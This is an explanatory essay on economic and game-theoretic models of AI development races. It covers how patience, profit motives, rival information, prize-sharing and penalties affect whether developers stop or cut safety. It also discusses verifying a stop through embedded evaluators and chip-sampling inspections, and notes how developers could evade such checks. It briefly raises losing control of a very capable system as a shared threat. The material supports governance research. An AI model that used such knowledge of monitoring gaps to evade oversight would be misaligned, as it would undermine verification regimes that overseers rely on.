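In Jones's model, a more patient planner accepts less risk for wealth alone but more risk if AI also lengthens lives. With γ = 2 and infinite consumption, lowering the discount rate (net of births) from 1 per cent to −0.45 per cent reduces the acceptable risk without health gains from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent, because a patient society has a longer future to lose and ordinary growth would make it rich in time anyway. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change in the discount rate raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 per cent, because the lower death rate makes the future with AI count for about eleven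 times as much as the future without it.

### Profit and lives

Fudenberg and Koh's rule that a developer stops when λ reaches α is Jones's rule with v = 1, because a developer that dies loses only its profits. A person who dies loses a life worth about six times what that person consumes, and a developer that counts only profit ignores that loss.

For example, suppose that progress adds 10 per cent a year to a developer's profit and to everyone's consumption, and that the hazard rate starts at 1 per cent a year and grows by a factor of about 1.5 each year. Two developers that can see each other stop would continue for 5.8 years, until the hazard rate reached 10 per cent, with a 20 per cent chance of disaster along the way. With v held at 6, a planner would stop after 1.3 years, when the hazard rate reached 1.7 per cent, with a total chance of disaster of about 1.7 per cent. The developers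 go too far only because they undervalue the loss, not because of any problem with trust or detection.

A developer also ignores how many people it puts at risk. Jones (2025) notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, which makes avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death worth $100,000 per person, or $34 trillion for about 340 million Americans. A developer worth $1 trillion that counted only its own value would treat the same risk as an expected loss of $10 billion.

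Fudenberg and Koh's models leave out the public's gains as well as its losses. If faster progress would cure diseases, a planner might accept a risk that would make a profit-seeking developer stop. Jones's results suggest that the planner's choice depends more on whether AI would lengthen lives than on how rich it would make people.

### When standing still is dangerous

Jones's planner can avoid the risk from AI by not using it. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) object that stagnation is not safe if a risky technology already exists. They separate "state risk", which comes from having a technology, from "transition risk", which comes from the experiments that lead to the next one. Progress can lower state risk by bringing protective technology sooner. It can also make people richer and so more willing to pay for safety. With γ = 2, doubling consumption raises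 v from 6 to 13 in Jones's formula. This second effect holds even if the planner cares little about the distant future, because people also want to protect their own lives.

Faster progress adds to transition risk if hurried experiments are more dangerous than slow ones, but not if it only brings the same experiments forward. Even in the first case, the safest growth rate is above zero whenever there is any state risk, according to a passage quoted in the blog post *Strategy* (2026).

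An invented example shows why. Suppose society must get through a dangerous stage of technology that takes 20 years at normal speed, and existing technology carries a risk of 1 per cent a year until it does. Experiments add 0.25 per cent a year at normal speed, and this added risk grows with the square of the speed. The total chance of disaster is 35 per cent at half speed, 22 per cent at normal speed, 18 per cent at double speed and 22 per cent at four times normal speed. If society stands still, disaster is eventually certain. Below double speed, going faster brings both more consumption and less risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the safest growth rate is typically positive and "may easily be high", but how high depends on how much of the risk comes from existing technology and how much from experiments, which is hard to measure for AI.

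In a race between two developers, stopping becomes much harder if even part of the danger remains after both stop. Suppose the patient pair's hazard rate falls from 1 to 0.4 when both stop, instead of to zero. Each then discounts the future after a joint stop at 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5, the same rate the impatient pair applies to a safe future. All five payoffs match the impatient pair's, so the patient developers also need 71 per cent trust to stop together, and neither will stop first at any level of trust.

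## Does it help if rivals know more about each other?

In many of these models, developers race because each doubts what the other will do. Whether they would race less if they knew more about each other depends on what they learn. A developer could learn how capable its rival is, how to build its own systems more safely, or whether its rival has stopped. Sharing safety methods generally reduces the danger, but knowing a rival's capability can increase it.

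### How capable the rival is

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI, in which no team can stop. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses only its level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

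A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e is the "enmity" between the teams. When e = 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when e = 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

For example, suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2, both know this, and e = 0.5. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can overtake it only by choosing a safety level just below s − 0.3. Winning that way is worth about s − 0.3 to the laggard, while losing is worth 0.5s. The laggard therefore tries to overtake if s is above 0.6, so the leader chooses 0.6 and wins, with a 40 per cent chance of disaster.

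In general, if the best team leads the next by Δ, its safety is

$$s=\frac{\Delta}{e},$$

up to the maximum of 1. With e = 1 the chance of disaster in the example rises to 70 per cent. If e stays at 0.5 but the gap shrinks from 0.3 to 0.1, it rises to 80 per cent.

Armstrong and colleagues average over all the capabilities that chance might produce and compare three situations. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

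| Teams | e | μ | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In every row, danger is lowest when the teams know nothing. A team that knows nothing expects to win as often as any other. Cutting its safety a little adds danger every time it wins, but changes who wins only when the scores are almost equal.

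If each team knows only its own capability, strong teams are careful and weak teams take risks, so the danger comes from races in which every team is weak. If all capabilities are public, the danger comes from races in which the top two teams are close. Close races are more common than uniformly weak ones when μ is large, which is why making capabilities public usually increases the danger. The last row is an exception because it combines low enmity with a small μ, so cutting safety affects who wins more than capability does.

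More teams usually mean more danger, as the first two rows show. But if each team knows only its own capability and μ is large, extra teams can reduce it, because at least one team is likely to be strong and therefore careful. With e = 0.5 and μ = 6, the chance of disaster falls from 2.1 per cent with two teams to 0.5 per cent with five. If everyone's capability is public, it rises from 8 to 19 per cent.

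In this model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. A number m, called decisiveness, sets how much a lead in score matters. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 per cent chance of winning if m = 1, 65 per cent if m = 6 and 88 per cent if m = 20.

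Knowledge of a rival's capability then has two opposite effects. States that learn that they are far apart compete less, and states that learn that they are close cut safety to get ahead. Solving the model for e = 0.9 shows the size of both effects:

| Gap in capability that both states know about | Chance of disaster, m = 6 | Chance of disaster, m = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 89% |
| 0.5 | 46% | 54% |
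| 1 | 10% | 4% |

If m is only 2, two equal states choose complete safety, because cutting corners would hardly improve their chances.

Averaged over all gaps, public knowledge increases the danger only when small leads matter a lot. With e = 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when m is above 6 and less dangerous when it is below 6. The difference can be small. If the higher score always wins, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a risk of about 49 per cent at these values whether capabilities are public or private.

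Decisiveness can rise during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium an atomic bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists still published important results on fission. By 1942, the United States could forecast fairly accurately how long a bomb would take, and it spent heavily on building one. Openness may therefore be safe early in a race but dangerous near the end. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a technology is an improved version of an existing one, which may describe AI models that developers improve by known methods. But they say that decisiveness is hard to measure.

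Two of their historical cases date from 1957. In October the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik, the first satellite. The United States was close behind, gave its own programme priority and launched a satellite four months later. That autumn the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, also boasted about Soviet long-range missiles without proving his claim. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to build missiles of its own. By 1961, when it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4, it had 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that honest disclosure might have prevented this build-up. Their model fits the next few years less well, because the United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965 even though it knew that it had a wide lead.

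A wide gap does not always make a race safer in theory either. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an earlier model in which a wider gap raises the risk when enmity is high. They find that a race becomes more dangerous if the loser's system can cause a disaster too, because each state then shares the benefit of its caution with its rival and so invests less in safety. If both systems count equally towards the risk, enmity is 0.9 and neither state knows its capability, each cuts its safety by up to 45 per cent.

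Even where knowing more about rivals makes a race more dangerous, it may help developers reach an agreement. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends Armstrong and colleagues' model by having each developer pledge part of any enormous profit to good causes. The pledge makes winning less attractive compared with losing, which lowers the effective enmity.

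If two developers have e = 1 and a known gap of 0.3, the leader's safety is 0.3 without a pledge. It rises to 0.48 when each developer pledges to give away half of the prize if it wins and values money given away at 60 per cent of money kept. Despite the pledge, the leader's expected payoff also rises, from 0.30 to 0.38, and the laggard's rises from 0 to 0.14. Bova and colleagues find that developers are often willing to accept a wider range of pledges when they know each other's capabilities.

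### How to build safely

Developers can share safety methods without telling each other how close they are to winning. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a method that halves the progress a team gives up for a given level of safety has the same effect as doubling every team's capability. With two teams, public capabilities, e = 1 and μ = 2, such a method would cut the chance of disaster from 42 to 23 per cent.

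A leader may be reluctant to give away useful knowledge. In *The IAEA Solution*, a draft paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Stafford and Trager (2022) propose that the leader ask for restraint in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power and checks that they are not building weapons. In Stafford and Trager's model, the leader can share not only safety methods but any technology it has already tested, so the laggard need not repeat the leader's accidents.

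Two states play a repeated game in which each chooses, in every period, whether to do research. Research costs money, may produce a discovery and may cause an accident that harms both states. Each new discovery by the more advanced state has some chance of being "transformative AI", which ends the race. The winner then benefits in every later period, and the loser suffers a loss.

Under the proposed deal, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one of its older ones, so the gap between them stays the same. If either breaks the deal, they go back to competing permanently.

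The deal holds if both states expect at least as much from keeping it as from breaking it. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, it holds only when the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. With a gap of one, the laggard has a good enough chance of winning that it prefers to race. With a gap of three or more, the leader is so likely to win that it stops sharing. Stafford and Trager call this the "Goldilocks effect".

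If the gap is so wide that the laggard can never catch up, their payoffs lead to a simple condition for the leader to keep sharing:

$$\frac{b}{2}\le f.$$

Here b is what one ordinary discovery earns per period, and f is the expected harm per period that the leader suffers from accidents in the laggard's research. A state earns all of b from a discovery that only it has, and half if both have it. By withholding a discovery, the leader earns an extra b/2 per period but provokes the laggard into doing its own research. On average, both the extra lead and the accidents last until the race ends, so the leader only has to compare b/2 with f.

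In the example, b/2 is 0.45 and f is 0.25, so a leader with a very wide lead breaks the deal. At a gap of two, the leader fears losing the race enough to keep the deal. A larger penalty for losing can therefore make a deal possible. When Stafford and Trager reduce that penalty from 4 to 1, the leader refuses to share at any gap.

Paying the laggard to stay out of the race may not work where sharing does. The leader pulls further ahead while it pays, until it has no reason to keep paying. A laggard that foresees this will not accept the payments. Sharing keeps the laggard close enough to threaten to rejoin the race.

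The deal can sometimes survive without monitoring. A laggard that can do research in secret may still keep to the deal if transformative AI is probably far off, or if accidents are likely or damaging, since an accident would also reveal the secret research. If the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, the leader can promise to share something on a fixed schedule. But an honest leader may have found nothing new to share by the scheduled date, and the laggard cannot tell this from cheating.

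Stafford and Trager's main historical evidence is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In the 1960s, several countries were close enough to building nuclear weapons that they could bargain, and they insisted on access to civilian nuclear technology in return for not building them. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. However, some studies the draft cites found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons. Shared AI technology could have the same drawback, because it would bring the laggard closer to the system the deal is meant to keep it from building. If the deal then broke down, the two would be in a closer race than if the laggard had dropped out.

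### Whether the rival has stopped

A developer can stop first more easily if its rival will learn of the stop quickly, though quick news can also make a joint stop harder to arrange. Pacing is harder to sustain when rivals see new models only after a long lag. In the earlier trust example, with a hazard rate of 1 per year and an average delay of six months, there was a one-in-three chance of disaster before the rival learned of a stop. An average delay of a month and a half would cut that chance to 11 per cent, and a week would cut it to 2 per cent.

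An outside observer could confirm a stop without publishing anything about capability, which would avoid the danger that Armstrong and colleagues describe. Some AI companies have begun to admit such observers, called embedded evaluators. In October 2026, Anthropic started giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic says that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some information, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that the agreements do not provide the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

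Embedded evaluators could detect a change of course early. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic says that these evaluators would be able to observe training, speak with staff and examine how it builds and deploys models. They might notice within days that a large training run had started or ended. Tests of finished models come much later. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that, until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. By then the company might have been using it internally for a long time.

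The evaluators' stated task is to assess risk. To confirm that a company has stopped, they would have to quickly answer a narrower question, such as whether it has trained any model above an agreed size since an agreed date. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims by developers, and a claim to have stopped could be one of them.

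Evaluators can still miss a great deal. METR's team at Anthropic has six people. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued that six people cannot audit a whole laboratory. The arrangement is voluntary, so a company that wanted to resume racing could end it, although rivals might take that as a warning. The evaluation by Accenture, a consulting company, also raises doubts because Anthropic will fund it and the two companies already had a business partnership.

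Evaluators also depend on what employees are willing to tell them. OpenAI dismissed three employees in autumn 2026, according to a CNBC article that appeared in Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them said they believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed their account and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information.

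Evaluators inside American companies cannot find out what a Chinese developer is doing, which was Amodei's main worry at Davos. To learn this about each other, each side would need observers inside the other's laboratories or some way of checking from outside.

**Reports on unreleased models** are less of a burden on a company than a permanent observer, but they are slower. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires large developers to send a state office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. If a developer stopped at a random moment, its next quarterly summary would come a month and a half later on average, plus the time needed to write it. The law exempts these summaries from public-records requests, so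 rivals would not normally see them.

Rivals can read a developer's public reports, but the developer largely decides what goes into them. Outside review makes them more credible, and METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. Mowshowitz also welcomed OpenAI's release of data on its models' perplexity over time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a falling figure indicates progress. Such data could help a rival judge whether a developer had slowed down, but only up to the last model included. Unlike a simple confirmation that the developer had stopped, it would also reveal how capable the models are.

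**Checks on large computing clusters** could work between countries that would not let each other's evaluators into their laboratories. Large data centres need a lot of electricity and cooling, so outsiders can often find them and estimate their size, but cannot easily tell what they are being used for. A developer that stops building new models still runs its existing ones for customers, so its power use may hardly fall. It could also move chips from serving customers to training without any visible change.

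Inspectors would therefore need evidence from the chips themselves. Mauricio Baker and colleagues proposed in 2025 that countries combine security features built into AI chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and checks that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. If a check reliably showed what a chip had been doing, inspectors could check a random sample instead of every chip. If a developer secretly used 1 per cent of its chips for forbidden training, a sample of 100 chips would include at least one of them 63 per cent of the time, and a sample of 300 would do so 95 per cent of the time. With monthly inspections, the average wait between the start of the training and the next inspection would be about two weeks.

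Such inspections would miss research that needs few chips, including research into methods that make later training cheaper. They would also miss chips that inspectors did not know about. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the Soviet Union ran its biological weapons programme in closed cities that most maps left out. A large data centre is harder to hide than a biological laboratory, but a developer could spread the work over several smaller ones, so inspectors would also need records of who bought the chips.

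## Why do some models say that danger will not slow the race?

In Fudenberg and Koh's models, enough danger makes each developer willing to stop or slow down if its rival does too. Other economists have built models in which developers carry on however great the danger is. The two kinds of model differ in what a developer gets if it holds back, even when a disaster does the same harm in both.

### When waiting gives no protection

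Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two developers that are both close to AGI. The first to deploy it ends the race. With probability s the system is safe, and the first developer gets its whole value, V, while the second gets nothing. Otherwise there is a disaster that costs each of them D. Deploying costs I, so going first is worth

$$sV-(1-s)D-I,$$

and coming second is worth

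$$-(1-s)D.$$

A developer deploys when going first is worth more than coming second. The expected damage is the same in both cases, so it cancels out of the comparison, and the only condition left is that V exceeds I/s. Tan calls this the "cancellation effect".

Suppose that deploying costs 10 and the system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe. A developer facing rivals then deploys once V passes 12.5. If a disaster would cost each developer 100, a developer without rivals would wait until V passed 37.5, because the value has to cover an expected loss of 20 as well as the cost of 10. Tan calls the range between 12.5 and 37.5 the "suicide region". At a value of 25, for example, a developer expects to lose 10 by going first and 20 by coming second, so it deploys despite the expected loss.

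In Tan's model, waiting lacks the usual advantage of letting a rival make the first mistake, because that mistake hurts the developer as much as its own would. Waiting also gives the developer time to make its own system safer, but that time is useless if the rival deploys in the meantime.

Doubling the damage to 200 raises the upper end of the region from 37.5 to 62.5 and leaves the lower end at 12.5, so the region becomes twice as wide. Developers still deploy at the same point as before, but more of the values at which they deploy are too low to justify the risk.

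Danger can speed up the race if each developer thinks that its own system is safer. Suppose each gives its own system an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's 70 per cent. If the damage rises from 50 to 100, the V above which each developer deploys falls from 6.25 to zero, because it fears its rival's system more than its own. Tan therefore doubts that a "warning shot", a serious accident that people survive, would slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs.

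### Penalties and shared prizes

A penalty that only the deploying developer pays does not cancel. In the example, with a damage of 100, it has this effect:

| Penalty if the system is unsafe | Developers deploy once V passes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 100 | 37.5 |
| 200 | 62.5 |

A penalty equal to D raises the trigger to the point at which a developer without rivals would deploy. Tan recommends a penalty of 2D, which raises the trigger to the point that a planner who counts the damage to both developers would choose.

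Nobody could collect the penalty after a global disaster, so Tan proposes that developers deposit the money beforehand. They would lose it if they deployed without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything went wrong. Tan concedes that no company or country could deposit twice the cost of global ruin. But a penalty that does not depend on a disaster can be much smaller and deter developers just as well, because a certain loss of 40 is the same expected loss as a 20 per cent chance of losing 200.

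Sharing the prize reduces the gain from being first. If the second developer receives 40 per cent of the value, the trigger also rises to 62.5. If the two share equally, neither gains anything by being first.

### The outcome in which nobody deploys

Tan's condition compares going first with coming second. At a value of 25, there is also a third possibility:

| | Damage of 100 | Damage of 200 |
|---|---|---|
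| Go first | −10 | −30 |
| Come second | −20 | −40 |
| Neither deploys | 0 | 0 |

A developer that expects its rival to hold back does better by holding back too. If both try to deploy and each is equally likely to be first, each expects a payoff of −15 with the smaller damage and −35 with the larger. This makes the game a trust dilemma, and the trust needed to hold back falls from 33 to 14 per cent when the damage doubles. Danger therefore restrains developers once this third outcome is possible.

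Tan's own comparison with nuclear weapons shows the same thing. A country that does not strike first in a nuclear standoff survives, so the more destructive the war would be, the less willing it is to strike. Tan argues that AI is different because the race is already under way and each side must assume that the other will deploy. But developers in Fudenberg and Koh's model are also racing from the start, and they can still stop.

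There is a better argument for Tan's conclusion. Suppose both developers hold back and can see each other, but the value of AGI, V, keeps rising while its safety stays at 80 per cent. Once V passes 37.5, each will deploy whatever the other does. When V is 37, deploying is worth −0.4 and coming second is worth −20, so each would rather deploy slightly early than risk coming second. The same reasoning then applies at 36, and so on down to 12.5. Restraint is therefore stable only if V will never rise enough to justify the danger.

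In Tan's model, a developer left alone would eventually deploy, so backward induction makes both developers hurry. It has the opposite effect in Fudenberg and Koh's stopping model, because a developer left alone would stop once the danger outgrew the gains from progress. Greater danger still helps in Tan's model by raising the value at which a lone developer would deploy, which makes it less likely that this value is ever reached.

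### More firms and more money

Tan's developers choose only when to deploy. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms also choose how to divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the chance of "doom" (the paper's term) but delays AGI.

If the same total resources are divided among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed, and the risk rises. Beyond a critical number of firms, reaching AGI has a negative expected value even for the winner, but the firms still race. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three researchers work, reports Dziuda's explanation that a catastrophe affects a firm whether or not it takes part, so it may as well try to win.

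An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a safe win is worth 1, a disaster is worth −9 to every firm, and the risk of disaster is 5 per cent with two firms and 15 per cent with six. Winning is then worth 0.5 with two firms and −0.5 with six. But with six firms, letting a rival win is worth −1.35, so each firm still prefers to be first. The critical number of firms in this example is the one at which the risk passes 10 per cent, because winning is then worth less than zero.

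Whether it is good for each firm to have more resources depends on the same critical number of firms. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner. Below that number they can also lower the risk, because firms spend some of them on safety, but above it they raise the risk. A limit on computing power could therefore raise the risk in a market with few firms. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. Mergers could also help, since they leave fewer firms to share the same resources.

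Firms can also gain by committing to a slower and safer approach. If the commitment is convincing, competitors should slow down in response, and all of them may be better off. Fudenberg and Koh describe the model as a static game, so firms in it cannot watch a rival slow down and then follow. A commitment made in advance partly makes up for this. Bueno de Mesquita adds that a firm may support industry-wide regulation out of self-interest, because common rules relieve the pressure to cut safety.

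A public project could also lower the risk, even though it adds a competitor. According to UChicago Harris, it would have to put safety ahead of speed, which might then encourage private firms to be more careful.

More firms mean more danger in some models but not in others. In Polborn's *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), a disaster strikes if an unsafe activity passes an unknown threshold. The danger arises once there are two competitors, and each additional one makes the others less reckless. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding teams can also reduce the danger.

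### Deploying too early or waiting too long

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models a less extreme market. Two firms can each deploy an AI system now, or test it privately and perhaps deploy it later. Deploying reveals whether the system is safe, and the firm can withdraw an unsafe one after the first period. A firm that deploys a safe system early keeps a share k of the later market, where k is more than half but less than all.

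If private tests find every flaw, early deployment brings no extra knowledge. Let E be the expected profit from deploying alone in the first period, and suppose that it is negative. Both firms would then earn more by waiting. Each nevertheless deploys early, whatever the other does, if

$$\delta\,b\left(k-\tfrac12\right)>-E,$$

where b is the chance that both systems are safe and δ is the weight of the second period. If the left side is smaller than −E but larger than half of it, there are two equilibria, one in which both deploy early and one in which both wait. Choi and colleagues call the first a race driven by the fear of missing out.

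For example, suppose a safe system earns 1 per period for a firm that has the market to itself, and an unsafe one costs it 4.5. Both systems share the same flaws and have a 20 per cent chance of being unsafe, and the two periods count equally. Then E is −0.1, and the payoffs depend on how much of the later market the first firm keeps:

| Share kept, k | Deploy early alone | Both wait | Both deploy early | Wait alone | Game |
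|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.16 | prisoner's dilemma |
| 60% | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.32 | trust dilemma |
| 55% | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.36 | each waits whatever the other does |

Danger does slow this race. If the chance that the systems are unsafe rises from 20 to 30 per cent, both firms wait even when k is 80 per cent. Only a firm that deploys an unsafe system bears the loss from its failure, so that loss no longer cancels out when a firm compares deploying with waiting.

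Firms can also wait longer than is good for them. Suppose the chance of an unsafe system is 25 per cent, private tests catch 70 per cent of unsafe systems, and k is 55 per cent. If both firms deploy early, each earns about 0.19. But a firm that waits while its rival deploys earns 0.34, because it learns from the rival's trial without bearing the risk. Both therefore wait, and each earns only 0.09. This may still be better for the public, since the firms count only the damages they have to pay. Choi and colleagues find that early deployment is usually undesirable if the harm to society is large enough.

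Choi and colleagues also calculate how much of the harm a firm should pay for. If consumers gain as much from a safe system as the firm earns, the firm should pay for half of the harm, since it receives half of the benefit. In the example, the cost of 4.5 is therefore the right amount if an unsafe system does 9 of harm. Yet even with this cost, both firms deploy too early at k = 80 per cent. Liability can align the firms' joint interest with the public's but cannot by itself stop them from racing each other, so they see a case for direct regulation such as the European Union's AI Act.

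### Changing one assumption at a time

The simplest version of the stopping model shows which assumptions matter most. Each developer earns 1 per year, technology does not affect profit, and r is 0.1. The table gives the value to a developer of stopping now and of racing on, after one change at a time:

| Change to the model | Rival | Stop or race on, λ = 1 | Stop or race on, λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
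| None | has stopped | 10 or 0.91 | 10 or 0.32 |
| There is a finish line | has stopped | 10 or 16.25 | 10 or 7.2 |
| A stopped developer keeps 5% of its profit | has stopped | 0.5 or 0.91 | 0.5 or 0.32 |
| The rival never answers a stop | races forever | 0.91 or 0.91 | 0.32 or 0.32 |
| The rival never answers, but each developer causes half the danger | races forever | 1.67 or 0.91 | 0.63 or 0.32 |

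A finish line can keep developers racing despite the danger. Suppose a developer racing alone needs two years on average to reach the finish, after which it earns 5 per year forever, in safety. At λ = 1, it has a one-in-three chance of finishing before a disaster, which is high enough that it would keep racing even if its rival stopped. The rival foresees this and does not stop either. At λ = 3, the chance falls to one in seven and the developer stops.

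A developer that keeps only 5 per cent of its profit after stopping also continues to race at λ = 1 and stops at λ = 3.

If the rival does not respond when a developer stops, the developer gains nothing by stopping, whatever the hazard rate, and it races if stopping costs it even a little profit. Of the changes in the table, only removing the rival's response makes the size of the danger irrelevant, as Tan claims it is.

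If each developer's work causes half the danger, a developer can make itself safer by stopping alone, and it does so even though its rival never will. A similar change to Tan's model has a similar effect. If the second developer suffered only half the damage, the value that triggers deployment would rise from 25 to 37.5 as the damage doubled from 100 to 200.

Tan therefore agrees with Fudenberg and Koh that a developer gets no safety by stopping alone, but they disagree about whether its rival will follow. A finish line matters mainly because it gives the rival a reason to keep racing.

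### Which assumptions fit AI companies today

The argument for a finish line is that some advantages build on themselves. Choi and colleagues point out that users' corrections and questions help a company improve its model, and that customers find it hard to leave a system that has learned their habits. A company with better models can also use them to write the code for the next ones. As training costs rise, the market can support fewer companies.

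On the other side, Choi and colleagues cite work by Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright, who found that data gives less of an advantage if rivals can get it too or if a model soon stops learning from it. Several companies sell competing AI models today and none has taken the whole market, which is closer to the market in Choi and colleagues' model than to a race with one winner. But Tan's assumption is about a future system, and sales of present models are weak evidence of what the first AGI would be worth.

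A company that stopped would probably keep some of its profit for a while, because its customers have built its models into their work. It would also save the cost of training new models. But Choi and colleagues note that the valuations of leading private laboratories have doubled about every six months, and investors who paid for that growth might abandon a company that gave it up. The share of profit a company must keep for following a rival's stop to be worthwhile depends on the danger. In the simple example, it must keep at least 9 per cent at λ = 1 and at least half at λ = 0.1.

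Whether a company can protect itself by holding back depends on the kind of accident. If a developer lost control of a very capable system, companies that had stopped would suffer along with everyone else, as Tan and Fudenberg and Koh assume. A faulty product mostly harms its own customers and the company that sold it, which fits Choi and colleagues' model better. Companies may therefore be careful about ordinary failures but still race despite the risk of losing control.

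The evidence is weakest on whether rivals would respond if a developer stopped, and they might not even see that it had. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If they are right, Tan is wrong to treat the rival's pace as fixed, and a developer that races because it fears its rival helps to speed that rival up.

Of the four assumptions, the finish line is the hardest to judge, and developers' beliefs about it can affect the race even if they are wrong. A developer that expects no finish line still has reason to hurry if it thinks its rival expects one. An agreement to stop would then have to settle who may eventually deploy AGI and how the others would share in its value. Otherwise, each side could expect a final sprint.

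## Do people and language models race as the models predict?

The developers in most of these models work out their best reply and expect their rivals to do the same. Real people may not, so researchers have had people, and later language models, play a simple race game. The game comes from evolutionary game theory, which assumes that players copy whoever earns more instead of calculating the best strategy.

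### A race among imitators

In the original game, from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), two developers work safely or unsafely in each round. Safe work costs more. Unsafe work is faster, for example 1.5 times as fast, but may cause a setback that wipes out the developer's own earnings. The developers share a small benefit every round, and the first to finish wins a large prize.

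If the finish is near, the prize matters far more than the benefits along the way. Suppose it works out at 100 for each round that a safe developer needs to finish. Two safe developers tie and average 50 each. An unsafe developer finishes in two thirds of the time, so against a safe rival it averages 150, multiplied by its chance of avoiding a setback. Two unsafe developers average half of that each. In the notation used earlier, this gives:

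| Chance of a setback | T | R | P | S | Game | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 120 | 50 | 60 | 0 | deadlock | no amount is enough |
| 60% | 60 | 50 | 30 | 0 | prisoner's dilemma | no amount is enough |
| 70% | 45 | 50 | 22.5 | 0 | trust dilemma | 82% |
| 90% | 15 | 50 | 7.5 | 0 | trust dilemma | 18% |

Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones once the chance of a setback passes 33 per cent. But imitation favours safe play only if safety is the better choice for a developer who thinks its rival has a 50 per cent chance of being safe. That requires a setback chance above 78 per cent. Between 33 and 78 per cent, players who copy success end up racing even though they would all earn more by being safe.

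Reciprocity does not help when the finish is near. A conditionally safe player starts safely and then copies its rival's last move. Against an unsafe rival, it falls behind in the first round and never catches up, so it loses the prize just as an always-safe player does, and both need the same 78 per cent.

If the finish is very distant, the earnings in each round matter most, and losing out in one round matters little. With the payoffs that Han and colleagues use, and no chance that anyone detects unsafe work, imitation favours conditional safety once the chance of a setback passes 25 per cent. It favours unconditional safety only once that chance passes 64 per cent, because an always-safe player loses out in every round against an unsafe rival.

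The 25 per cent threshold favours reciprocity because the payoffs spare a conditional player any setback, even though it plays unsafe from the second round on against an unsafe rival. When Han and colleagues let a setback wipe out both players' earnings, the threshold rises to 50 per cent. Sharing the damage therefore makes unsafe play more common in a distant race, because a careful player also loses its earnings when its rival has a setback. It changes almost nothing in a near race, because the loser has little to lose.

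More competitors also make safety harder to sustain. With five developers and a near finish, the threshold rises from 78 to 94 per cent, because a single unsafe developer can take the prize from the rest. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) simulated networks in which a few developers compete with many others and most compete with only a few. Unsafe play was much less common in these networks than in those where every developer had the same number of rivals.

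### People in the race game

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment. Participants played in pairs as rival companies. A safe choice moved a company forward by one step and an unsafe choice by one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after the fifth each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The company that was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2.

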